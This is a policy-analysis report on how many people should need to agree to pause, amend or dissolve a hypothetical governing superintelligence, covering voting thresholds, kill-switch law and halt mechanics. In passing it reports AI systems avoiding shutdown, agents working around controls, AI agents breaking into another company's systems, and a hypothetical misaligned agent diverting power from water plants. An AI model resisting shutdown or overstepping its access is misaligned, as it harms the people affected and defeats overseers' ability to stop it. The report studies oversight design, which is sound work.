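# Pausing or dissolving a governing superintelligence: how many people should each decision need?

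## A governing superintelligence and the two-threshold proposal

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Most writing on the subject is about how to build one safely, or whether to build one at all. Suppose someone builds one that is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people meant it to have, and people give it lasting authority over much of what governments now do. They would probably still want some way to stop it, which raises the question of how many of them should have to agree.

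In this report, a *steward* is a governing superintelligence. None exists, so any description is partly guesswork. A steward might run power grids and payment systems, plan the supply of medicines, settle disputes between states, and watch for people building weapons or rival AI systems. Unlike an adviser's recommendations, its decisions would take effect without a minister's signature.

A steward could keep track of far more detail than a ministry can. It would have no election to win and no use for a bribe, and it could hold states to agreements that they don't trust each other to keep. Someone who expects many companies and countries to build dangerous AI may also see one well-behaved system with authority over the rest as the least bad option.

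But people judge whether a superintelligence is aligned on the evidence they have when they hand over power, and they may be wrong. Its goals might contain a mistake that shows only in circumstances nobody tested, or they might suit the people who wrote them but not their grandchildren. Even if the steward does everything well, people might still prefer to govern themselves. If a hidden mistake has begun to cause harm, people need to halt the steward within minutes or hours. If they change their minds about who should govern, the decision can and probably should wait for a long debate and a vote.

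### The terms

A *pause* is a time-limited halt of some or all of the steward's activity, after which it can carry on unchanged. For example, anyone may press the red stop button beside an escalator, and doing so does not decide whether the building should have an escalator. *Resumption* is the return to activity, as when an attendant checks the steps and restarts the escalator with a key.

An *amendment* is a lasting change to the steward's goals, powers or rules, as when a tennis club rewrites its rulebook to admit children. *Dissolution* is the permanent end of the steward's authority, like the club closing for good and selling its courts.

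A *threshold* is the number or share of decision-makers who must agree for a decision to pass. A threshold above one half, such as two thirds, is a *supermajority*. Each threshold also fixes a *blocking minority*, the smallest group that can stop a decision by refusing to agree. If a body has n members and a decision needs k of them, the blocking minority is n − k + 1. For example, if a school board of nine needs six votes to close a school, any four members can keep it open. The formula assumes that a decision needs k votes however many members attend, so an absence has the same effect as a refusal.

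The *default* is what happens if nobody reaches a further decision before a deadline. For example, continuation is the default for a phone contract that renews unless the customer cancels. Defaults matter a good deal for AI because a designer can reverse them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running machines, describes proposals for processors that work only while someone keeps renewing their authorization. A system running on such chips would stop by default, instead of continuing as it would with an ordinary off switch.

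Perez also uses the escalator to show that a threshold of one lets anybody act but does not ensure that somebody will. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked stop button, though each had full authority to do so. He died ten days later.

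### The proposal and its rivals

Under the two-threshold proposal, a small *pause panel* can quickly halt the steward for a fixed time. Amendment and dissolution need a supermajority in a broad *assembly*, which may be the whole electorate. The table compares this proposal with the simplest alternatives, using an illustrative panel of nine and assembly of 600.

| Rule | Needed for a pause | Needed for dissolution | Smallest group that can block dissolution |
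|---|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds | 3 of the panel's 9 | 400 of 600 | 201 |
| One threshold for everything (simple majority) | 301 of 600 | 301 of 600 | 300 |
| Unanimity | 600 of 600 | 600 of 600 | 1 |
| One person with a switch | that person | that person | that person |
| No human power to stop | not possible | not possible | does not arise |

It seems reasonable to set a lower threshold for halting the steward than for dissolving it, because a mistaken halt is easier to undo. If three panel members halt the steward for no good reason, the halt expires and the steward resumes its work, although people may have suffered in the meantime. The decision may be irreversible if 400 members of the assembly dissolve it for no good reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, has described a related asymmetry between stopping and steering.

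A single threshold cannot easily suit both pausing and dissolving a governing superintelligence. Requiring 400 of 600 people to agree would delay an emergency pause while hundreds of them assemble, hear the evidence and vote, whereas requiring only three would let three people abolish a government. A single threshold does have the advantage of preventing disputes over whether an order is a pause or a disguised dissolution. With two thresholds, such a dispute is always possible, because a long enough pause looks much like a dissolution.

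Unanimity appeals to anyone who fears being outvoted, but it lets one member block any decision. The term can also mean that the steward needs everyone's consent to *continue*, which has the opposite effect because any one member can then end its rule.

A single person with a switch can act faster than any committee, but that person can also fall ill, take a bribe, give in to a threat or misjudge, with no colleague to step in. There is also a serious case for leaving people no power at all. If the steward is wiser and better-intentioned than any human group, most human interventions will be errors, and a panel with a switch is a constant target for blackmail. But this argument depends entirely on the original judgment that the steward is aligned, and giving people no power makes that judgment irrevocable when they know least about how the steward will behave.

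### Whose order counts

The comparison of thresholds assumes that the steward obeys every valid order to stop. If it does not, the difference between three votes and 400 hardly matters.

This is a strong assumption. Perez reviews a technical literature in which capable, goal-directed systems tend to acquire reasons to avoid shutdown, and notes that AI agents outside the laboratory have already begun to work around controls. One result in that review, by Benavoli and colleagues, is that a designer cannot rule out disobedience merely by penalizing it heavily, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for finishing a task. To ensure obedience, the command to stop has to rank above every other objective the system has.

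Grant that a designer has managed this. The political problem then gets sharper, because whoever can issue a valid stop order now outranks everything else the steward cares about. The steward must be able to tell a real order from a forged one, count the people behind it, and check that those people hold the office they claim. Perez makes a similar point about present systems: one that obeys anybody who asks plausibly is as easy to hijack as to halt. So "obedient" has to mean obedient to the right people acting in the right number, and the threshold is part of that definition. (A steward could obey every order to the letter and still sway the people who give them, which is a separate problem.)

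The rules for pausing even ordinary AI products are unsettled. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It complied but disputed the evidence and said that such orders should rest on a transparent statutory process. Access returned in stages and was fully restored by 1 July, after the company had trained a new safeguard. This was in effect a pause and a resumption. Perez observes that the order was an export-control measure, and that no law written for AI set out who could give it, on what evidence, or what would end it.

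### Present law

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

The fraction depends somewhat on how one counts. The forty include thirteen similar American state statutes on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make the fraction seven of 28. The forty also include voluntary standards and corporate policies, which were never likely to bind anyone. More importantly, only three of the seven act on a system while it is running; the others act on a service, its use or its licence.

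In the EU, only private parties can stop a high-risk system. Its human overseer must be able to interrupt it, and the business using it must suspend use when it has reason to see a risk. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown when lives are in imminent danger, so the threshold is effectively one person, though many officials hold the power. Vietnam requires operators to respond to a serious incident with measures that include suspending the system, and the competent agencies can also demand a suspension themselves. All three give the power to a firm, an official or an agency without specifying how many people must agree. According to Perez, none of the forty instruments fully sets out when a halted system may start again.

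Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm involving AI and found that in 972 of them, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In 632 of those, a stop was conceivable but some piece was missing, and in 506 of the 632 the missing piece was legal or institutional authority. For the most autonomous systems, however, the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 such cases. The classification is rough, because the two language models that did the first coding agreed only about 60 percent of the time on whether a stop was feasible. A steward would be highly autonomous, so the incident record gives no reassurance that the technical means to stop it would exist. The assumption that the steward obeys sets this technical problem aside and leaves the question of authority.

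The most developed American proposal would leave the decision to one person. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order. The power would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, and operators with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from them. The Secretary could use it only after a "covered incident", such as unintended conduct by the system that kills ten or more people, or interference with a lawful instruction to shut down.

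The bill sets no expiry date for an order. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and the halt stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. A federal appeals court can also review the order. The threshold is therefore one person, and the system stays off by default. The company must preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), so the system can be restarted. A two-threshold rule is meant to separate the power to pause from the power to dissolve, but without a time limit, the official who orders a pause can let it continue until it is a dissolution in practice, subject only to the court.

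The bill is not law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January, when unfinished bills lapse. The same article points out a gap in the bill, which excludes incidents in structured testing. The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, and that breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

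A rival bill from Senator John Kennedy would leave the decision to press the switch with the companies. Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*, relays a news agency report that Kennedy asked the Senate in September for unanimous consent to speed up the bill and failed. A single objection defeats such a request, so this is a small example of a blocking minority of one. Others oppose mandatory switches altogether. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, compares them to a 1990s American scheme for building government access into encryption, and argues that they would endanger the infrastructure they are meant to protect. The worry is stronger for a steward, since anyone who captured its switch would have power over everything it runs.

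### Halting development and halting a government

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that believes building superintelligence on the present path would probably cause human extinction, uses "off switch" in another sense, to mean the power to halt AI *development*. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on AI governance, which describes the situation as of April 2026, compares four courses the world might take and finds only one acceptable. In that one, states build the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict AI work everywhere, and then probably use them.

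MIRI's plan has two stages that look a little like two thresholds. A disaster might prompt a short pause, which would give governments time to arrange a lasting moratorium. The summary doesn't specify how many states or officials either stage would need, so it doesn't help decide where to set a threshold.

The two kinds of halt also interrupt different things. When laboratories stop training new models, hospitals and power stations keep running, and the harm is mostly that benefits arrive late. MIRI can therefore treat a long halt as the safe condition and ask for it to last. Halting a steward stops its work immediately, and neither halting it nor leaving it running is obviously the safe choice. A halt to development is harder to enforce, because it has to bind every country and company able to buy enough chips, with inspectors to check, whereas an order to an obedient steward has a single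 recipient.

So the case for being able to stop AI development does not carry over directly to a steward, and a short halt needs a plan for who does the steward's work during it. The AI Kill Switch Act contains a modest version of such a plan. The Secretary must consider, among other measures, moving an operation that depends on the halted system to a backup or an earlier version. But if a steward has run the power grid for thirty years, the backup might be engineers who have never run one.

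## Why stopping might need fewer people than steering

The case for a low pause threshold rests on three premises:

1. People can undo a pause, but they cannot undo a dissolution.
2. In a crisis, delay can cost more than a needless pause.
3. A decision that people can undo needs less agreement than one they cannot.

If all three hold, a pause should need fewer people than a dissolution. They seem plausible, but become less so as people come to depend on the steward to stay alive.

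### Yudkowsky's asymmetry

An early form of the argument appears in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and act where those idealized wishes agree. It would predict these wishes instead of holding a vote, and weigh their strength as well as their number, so a firm preference of 10 percent of humanity might offset a weak and confused preference of 60 percent.

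Yudkowsky proposed that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. People would need less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than a wide one, but more agreement to steer into a narrow range than a wide one. His reason concerns the limits of prediction and has little to do with emergencies. Predictions of what people would want get less reliable the further they reach, and he thought a prediction too shaky to justify a command could still justify a warning. If there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

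Only part of Yudkowsky's rule carries over to a pause panel. The panel's members are living people with evidence of their own, so nobody has to predict their idealized wishes. The more useful part is that narrower vetoes need less agreement. Under it, blocking one particular act, such as sending a new drug to every hospital, would be easy. Halting the whole steward is a much wider intervention, because it rules out nearly everything the steward would have done that day, so a full halt should probably need more agreement than a narrow one.

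He had second thoughts within about two days and left both versions in the essay. A rule that demands wide agreement for every positive change also makes it harder to fix the mistakes of whoever wrote the first version. He feared too much "inertia", and that people would need "unrealistic unanimity" to reach better rules. He worried most about rules for changing the rules, because people who have to compromise on everything also have to compromise on whether to stop requiring compromise. He therefore took the asymmetry out of the starting design, kept it as something people might adopt later, and suggested that people should be able to rewrite the starting design entirely if their agreement was strong enough.

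These second thoughts apply more to the assembly than to the panel, because a high threshold for amendment creates much more inertia than a low threshold for pausing. If the founders made a mistake in the steward's rules, a blocking minority can preserve both the mistake and the high threshold.

### The last judge

Yudkowsky also considered giving one person a veto. Before setting the AI irrevocably in motion, the programmers would choose a tolerant, broad-minded person as "last judge". The judge would look at the future the AI predicts and could approve or reject it, but not change it. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky wrote. A programmer who refuses has only declined to take part, but adjusting the outcome would in effect be taking over the world.

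He was unsure whether the design would need such a judge, and he thought setting one up safely would be hard. One problem is that even a good future may look horrifying. He imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, and asked whether the past should have a veto over the future.

A veto also becomes a way to steer if its holder uses it often enough. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Someone who rejects fifteen designs and accepts the sixteenth has used only a veto to pick one future out of sixteen, which is 4 bits of influence. A panel that halted the steward whenever it began a policy the panel disliked would be steering in the same way.

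*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes a variant in which the switch belongs to a predicted, idealized version of a person. Designers might go ahead with a project only because they trust the switch, and a bug might then keep it from working. Reckless people might remove it. Careful people might also disable it if it kept refusing, they decided it was faulty, and they feared a rival was about to launch something worse.

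The post's longest argument is about a switch that works. Suppose the designers try to idealize a man called Steve, but misunderstand what a human mind is and produce a mind that knows it isn't human. That mind might feel it has no business vetoing a human decision, and so approve an AI that Steve would have refused to help build if he had understood it.

Living panel members don't have Steve's problem, but the other dangers still apply. People may ignore the panel after several false alarms, and the founders may hand over more power than they would without it. The post compares the switch to a seat belt, which makes drivers less safe if they think it protects against everything. This is an argument against relying on a switch for safety, but the post leaves open whether to have one.

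The more important difference is that the last judge acts before the launch, when a refusal leaves humanity no worse off, while a panel acts once people depend on the steward. Switching it off then doesn't bring back the hospitals they had before.

### Can people undo a pause?

People can undo a pause in the sense that the steward resumes unchanged, but they cannot undo what happens in the meantime, such as the death of a patient whose drug delivery failed. If a full halt killed one person per million each day, a world of eight billion would lose 8,000 people a day. If the halt included the steward's defence work, any enemy would know when to attack, and a war that began during the pause would not end when the steward resumed.

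A halt can do lasting damage even when it kills nobody. Perez recounts the six-month moratorium that the US government imposed on deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The moratorium covered one industry, and a steward's work would be far broader.

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, and only the simplest is nearly harmless. Anyone can see the danger on an escalator, and stopping it usually makes riders safer. But an abrupt stop can throw people down, so engineers use a gradual "glide stop" for routine halts. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicize its stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

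A chemical plant is harder to stop. The running process controls heat and pressure, so cutting the power suddenly can cause the leak or explosion the operators want to prevent. They have to shut the plant down in a fixed order. After a refinery fire in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

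On a railway, stopping one train endangers the train behind it. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a train that stopped on the line to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next driver. On current trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations only alerts the driver, who chooses where to stop. A similar division seems sensible for a steward, with one person able to raise the alarm without special knowledge, and the decision to halt left to someone who can see what else a halt would endanger.

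Perez's hardest case is agentic AI, software that plans and carries out tasks through other systems with little supervision. Even an obedient steward's activity would be spread over many machines and organisations. Perez lists at least six places where people can halt a running agent, but each has a limit.

| Site | What a halt there does | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Stops new output | Other systems may still carry out instructions already sent |
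| Connections to tools and services | Cuts off one way of acting | The agent's program may retry or find another route |
| The server running that program | Stops the program there | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Stops answers to requests | The program keeps running, with requests to tools already issued |
| The processors | Denies the system computing power | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not how they run |
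| The electricity supply | Stops the local machines | Effects elsewhere continue, and records may be corrupted |

None of these can recall a payment or message already sent. An obedient steward could wind down its commitments in an orderly way, but it would have to keep acting for a while to do so. That is awkward if the panel ordered the pause because it distrusted the steward's goals.

The people who carry out a halt may not know what depends on the system running. In July 2013, a fire broke out in the lead locomotive of an oil train parked for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters shut the locomotive down, following the railway's instructions. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the resulting fire and explosions killed forty-seven people.

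The claim about dissolution needs softening too, because a later generation could reinstate the steward if engineers preserve its software. They would have to persuade people to accept a steward again, though, and states might by then have built weapons that it had been preventing. Leaving a steward in office can be just as hard to reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, but still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

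So the premise holds in a weaker form. After a pause, people can still choose whether to have a steward, but whether the pause does lasting harm depends on how much of the steward they halt and who takes over its work.

### Partial pauses and fallback services

A *partial pause* halts only some of the steward's activities. The panel might halt new drug approvals while deliveries continue, or halt the steward's work in a single region.

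Regulators and companies already do this on a smaller scale. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Perez also describes a recall of two million Teslas in which a software update added alerts and restrictions while every car stayed on the road. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's most serious category of hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and continued development in isolated test environments.

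A steward's founders could go further and define a *safe reduced mode* in advance. In this mode the steward might keep the power grid balanced, repeat existing medicine orders and maintain current defences. It would start nothing new, leave its own software alone, and take only actions that people could later reverse. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop that ends "in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act never defines one. For a steward, defining it would be a large part of the work.

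A reduced mode may keep running the function that is at fault. For example, if the steward is misusing the power grid, a pause that leaves it in control of the grid doesn't remove the danger. The panel therefore also needs a way to order a full halt, and people need a way to survive one.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to maintain a minimum service when an AI system stops, enough to triage patients, authorize payments or keep water running. He found no such duty in existing law. He adds that the authority that orders a stop should have its own plan, so that it can act without the systems it may be stopping. He illustrates the need for such planning with a scenario in which a misaligned agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days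 to return to capacity, and the population has no other supply.

Fallback systems, people who still have the necessary skills, and rehearsed handovers all make a halt less harmful, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue. Skills fade without use, so regular drills in which people run a hospital or a section of the grid without the superintelligence would probably be worth the disruption. These preparations also make it safer to let a few people order a pause, because a needless one would do less harm.

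### Delay and the value of waiting

Delaying a stop can do more harm than stopping needlessly. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If Hugging Face had waited for an explanation, the attack could have continued for days.

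But the premise is only that delay *can* do more harm. Suppose a halt does harm *h* and prevents harm *d* if the danger is real, which has probability *p*. On average, a halt is worthwhile when *p* × *d* is greater than *h*. If a halt does 10 units of harm and the danger would do 100, the panel should act when the probability of danger is above 10 percent. If the danger would do only 20, the panel should act only when the danger is more likely real than not. Dependence on the steward raises both *h* and *d*, since a steward that runs everything is harmful to halt and could also do enormous damage. There is no general rule for which grows faster.

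A halt can also give people time to learn something before an irreversible choice. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this for the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If better information is coming, a decision that rules out later choices has an extra disadvantage, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called *option value*.

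Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the steward has a serious hidden defect. Keeping it is worth 100 if it is sound and −300 if it is defective, while dissolving it is worth 0. If people had to make a permanent decision today, they would keep it, because keeping it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average. Now suppose that a month's inquiry would reveal whether it is defective. They would then keep a sound steward and dissolve a defective one, which is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 60 more than deciding today, before subtracting any losses from the delay.

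That loss depends on what the steward does during the inquiry. Suppose a full halt causes a loss of 10, while a partial pause causes a loss of 3 and prevents nine tenths of the damage that a defective steward would do in the month if nobody halted it. The table gives the average value of each course for three sizes of that damage.

| During the inquiry | Damage of 30 | Damage of 100 | Damage of 300 |
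|---|---|---|---|
| The steward keeps running | 74 | 60 | 20 |
| Full halt | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Partial pause | 76.4 | 75 | 71 |

If we compare only the first two rows, waiting without a halt is better as long as the possible damage is below 50. Most of the option value comes from postponing the final decision, which people can do while the steward keeps working. This suits a slow problem, such as a suspicion that the steward's schools are gradually letting minority languages die out. If a defective steward could do all its damage within the month, letting it run would bring the value back to 20, the same as with no inquiry.

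The partial pause does best in every column, but only because the example assumes that people halt the right part. If they halt the wrong part and prevent none of the damage, a partial pause is worth 57 in the middle column, worse than doing nothing. The example also assumes that people learn the truth from the inquiry. If they would learn nothing, a halt has no option value and still loses 10.

Another way to keep choices open, Perez suggests, is to require a delay between certain instructions and their irreversible effects. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, or a computer could keep a deleted file recoverable. Under such a rule, a steward would announce an irreversible act some days ahead, and the panel could stop that act without pausing anything else. The rule would need exceptions for cases where the delay is dangerous.

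### From reversibility to a number of people

If people can mostly undo a particular pause and delaying it would be harmful, acting on weaker evidence is justified. That doesn't settle how many people must agree, since an assembly of 600 could also decide to act on a 10 percent suspicion. The case for requiring fewer people is that large bodies take longer to decide, and each extra vote required adds another person who might insist on proof. A designer has to weigh these problems against the greater risk of error or abuse when few people decide.

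Existing law gives the premise mixed support. Under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can ask a court to stop dangerous pollution. If suing is not practicable, the regulator can issue its own order for up to sixty days, so the time limit takes the place of a second body's agreement. But a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to petition a court for an order. Both laws concern which institutions must agree, so neither helps decide how many votes a panel should need.

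Even if a halt is reversible for the steward, any deaths it causes are permanent. An hour-long power cut is temporary, yet few cities would let any three residents impose one.

So a broader pause should probably need more votes, as Yudkowsky's grading also suggests. One or two panel members might be enough to hold back a single irreversible act, and a few more could put the steward into its reduced mode. A full halt, including power and medicine, might need most of the panel. But the emergencies that call for a full halt may also be the fastest, leaving the least time to find the extra votes.

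## How many people should be able to order a pause

Suppose a pause panel has *n* members and any *k* of them can halt the steward by signing an order. A few mistaken members can halt a healthy steward if *k* is low, or keep a dangerous one running if *k* is high. The best *k* depends on how often members err, how often real danger arises, and how much worse it is to miss it than to pause for nothing.

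### A panel of twelve

Assume for now that each member studies the evidence alone. In a real danger each votes to pause with probability *a*, and otherwise with a smaller probability *b*. If their errors are independent, the number of votes follows the binomial distribution, which also describes how many heads come up in a series of coin tosses. Writing C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i members out of n:

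- chance of a missed alarm = sum of C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k − 1
- chance of a false alarm = sum of C(n, i) × bⁱ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 makes a difference only when exactly k members vote to pause. Let π be the chance of a real danger at any one review, M the extra loss from missing it, and F the loss from a needless pause. Then k is better than k + 1 if

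π × M × (chance of exactly k votes in a danger) > (1 − π) × F × (chance of exactly k votes without one)

and the threshold with the smallest expected loss is the lowest k that passes this test. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derived an equivalent rule for a company whose managers vote on which projects to accept. A good project takes the place of a real danger, and the profit from it takes the place of M.

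For example, suppose twelve members with a = 0.7 and b = 0.05 hold one review a week and face a real danger once every 520 weeks, or about ten years. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has a steward to measure them on.

| Signatures needed (k) | Real dangers missed | False alarms per review | Average time between false alarms | k is best if missing a danger costs this many times a needless pause |
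|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005% | 46% | 2 weeks | 12 million to 530 million |
| 2 | 0.002% | 12% | 8 weeks | 270,000 to 12 million |
| 3 | 0.02% | 2% | 1 year | 6,000 to 270,000 |
| 4 | 0.17% | 0.2% | 9 years | 140 to 6,000 |
| 5 | 0.95% | 0.02% | 105 years | 3 to 140 |
| 6 | 3.9% | 0.001% | 1,700 years | 0.07 to 3 |
| 9 | 51% | almost none | millions of years | below 0.00004 |

If a pause requires three signatures, the panel catches nearly every danger but halts a healthy steward about once a year. Requiring four reduces these needless pauses to one every nine years, and the panel still misses fewer than two dangers in a thousand. The two rules give different results only when exactly three people sign, which is about 11.7 times as likely in a safe week as in a dangerous one. Safe weeks are also 519 times as common, so requiring three signatures is better than requiring four only if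 missing a danger is more than about 6,000 times (11.7 × 519) as bad as a needless pause.

If each pause lasts a week, then at any ratio above 519, halting the steward permanently would be better than running it without a panel. The steward would be worth having only because of the panel's skill at spotting danger.

Requiring a three-quarters majority, which here means nine signatures, would cause the panel to miss 51 percent of real dangers. If a danger lasts several weeks, a second independent review would cut that share to 26 percent, but the additional dangers would be caught a week late.

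In this model, each extra signature multiplies the odds of a real danger by about 44. Two designers could therefore disagree about the costs by a factor of forty and still agree on four signatures. If a halt does 10 units of harm and prevents 100, as in an earlier example, the ratio is nine and five signatures are best. The model therefore gives a fairly stable answer of three to five out of twelve, as long as its assumptions hold.

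### When one signature is enough

If any member can halt the steward alone, false alarms will halt it almost every other week, even though each member errs only one week in twenty. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When each of several well-meaning people can act alone in a way that affects everyone, the person who most overestimates the benefit decides. In 1859, many Australians could have released wild rabbits, and a grazier called Thomas Austin did so because he thought a few would do little harm.

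In their model, an act has a true value and each person's estimate of it includes a random error. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly thinks a harmful act worthwhile, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person would go ahead 16 percent of the time, at least one of four people about half the time, and at least one of twelve 87 percent of the time. Requiring three of the twelve to agree would reduce the chance of going ahead to 29 percent, and requiring a majority of seven would reduce it to 0.1 percent.

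Requiring unanimity has the opposite fault, because the least worried person decides whether to pause. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. If all twelve panel members had to sign, they would fail to halt the steward in almost 99 percent of real dangers.

People can also correct for the curse without a vote, by acting only on stronger evidence than they would want if the choice were theirs alone. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, each of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four should wait for one above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the curse is therefore not a flaw in agents as such. But a written threshold is easier to follow. Without one, panel members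 would have to guess how cautious their colleagues are being, and if everyone overcorrects, nobody will sign the order to pause.

The curse is milder for acts that people can undo, although they may still waste resources undoing them or keep reversing each other's decisions. A needless pause is clearly less serious than the case of the rabbits. Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret record of American policy in Vietnam, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Another reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that lone actors have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse happened to push them in the right direction.

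After thirty years of good government by a superintelligence, a panel member might well hesitate to contradict it. If members are more likely to defer too much than to order a pause too readily, the threshold for a pause should be low. But the people who volunteer for the power to halt a superintelligence may be the ones who distrust it most, which would favor a higher threshold.

### Committees and chains of command

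A designer could have reviewers consider a proposal in sequence instead of voting together. Sah and Stiglitz compare a committee with two such arrangements. In a *hierarchy*, a proposal needs approval at every level of a chain. In a *polyarchy*, it passes from one reviewer to the next until somebody approves it. The table shows the results of their formulas for three reviewers with the same error rates as the panel members.

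| Arrangement | Approvals needed | Real dangers missed | False alarms per review | Average number of reviewers who look in a safe week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | all 3 | 66% | 0.01% | 1.05 |
| Committee | 2 of 3 | 22% | 0.7% | 3 |
| Polyarchy | any 1 | 3% | 14% | 2.85 |

A hierarchy saves effort because the first reviewer rejects most proposals, but in this example it also blocks two thirds of the justified ones. The American chain from workplace inspector to Secretary of Labor to court has roughly this form. In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. They were considering ordinary business projects, so their judgment is weak evidence about which is better for halting a government.

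The committee takes the most work, because every member reviews every case. Sah and Stiglitz point out that it also causes the least delay, because its members work simultaneously, while a hierarchy causes the most. For a pause panel, twelve salaries are trivial compared with the stakes, but a delay may not be, so a committee looks like the right form.

Their results also help in choosing the panel's size. The best threshold rises as a committee grows, but by less than one vote per added member. It should also be higher when good projects are rarer, which for a panel corresponds to dangers being rarer. If missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pause, 12 members should need four signatures and 24 should need eight. Moving from four of 12 to eight of 24 cuts missed dangers from 0.17 to 0.004 percent and false alarms from 0.2 to 0.001 percent. These figures assume that members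 err independently. If that were true and review took no time or money, a designer could keep adding members until errors practically disappeared, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

### Members who share their evidence

Panel members would read the same reports, listen to the same experts and probably have similar training. Suppose one real danger in ten leaves no trace in anything they can see, so they vote as they would in a safe week. Suppose also that in one safe week in a hundred, a false report persuades them as strongly as a real danger would.

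| Signatures needed | Missed, independent errors | Missed, shared errors | False alarms a year, independent | False alarms a year, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02% | 9.8% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.17% | 10.1% | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.95% | 10.9% | 0.01 | 0.52 |

When members share errors, the panel misses about a tenth of real dangers whichever threshold it uses. Requiring a fifth signature reduced false alarms from one every nine years to one a century when members erred independently, but it barely helps when they share errors, because a report that convinces four members usually convinces a fifth.

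An accident that Perez recounts suggests how a whole group can misread a warning. In 2014, alarms in the control room of DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, showed rising pressure. The staff blamed a long-standing problem with condensate in the pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. More staff with the same experience of those pipes might well have reached the same conclusion.

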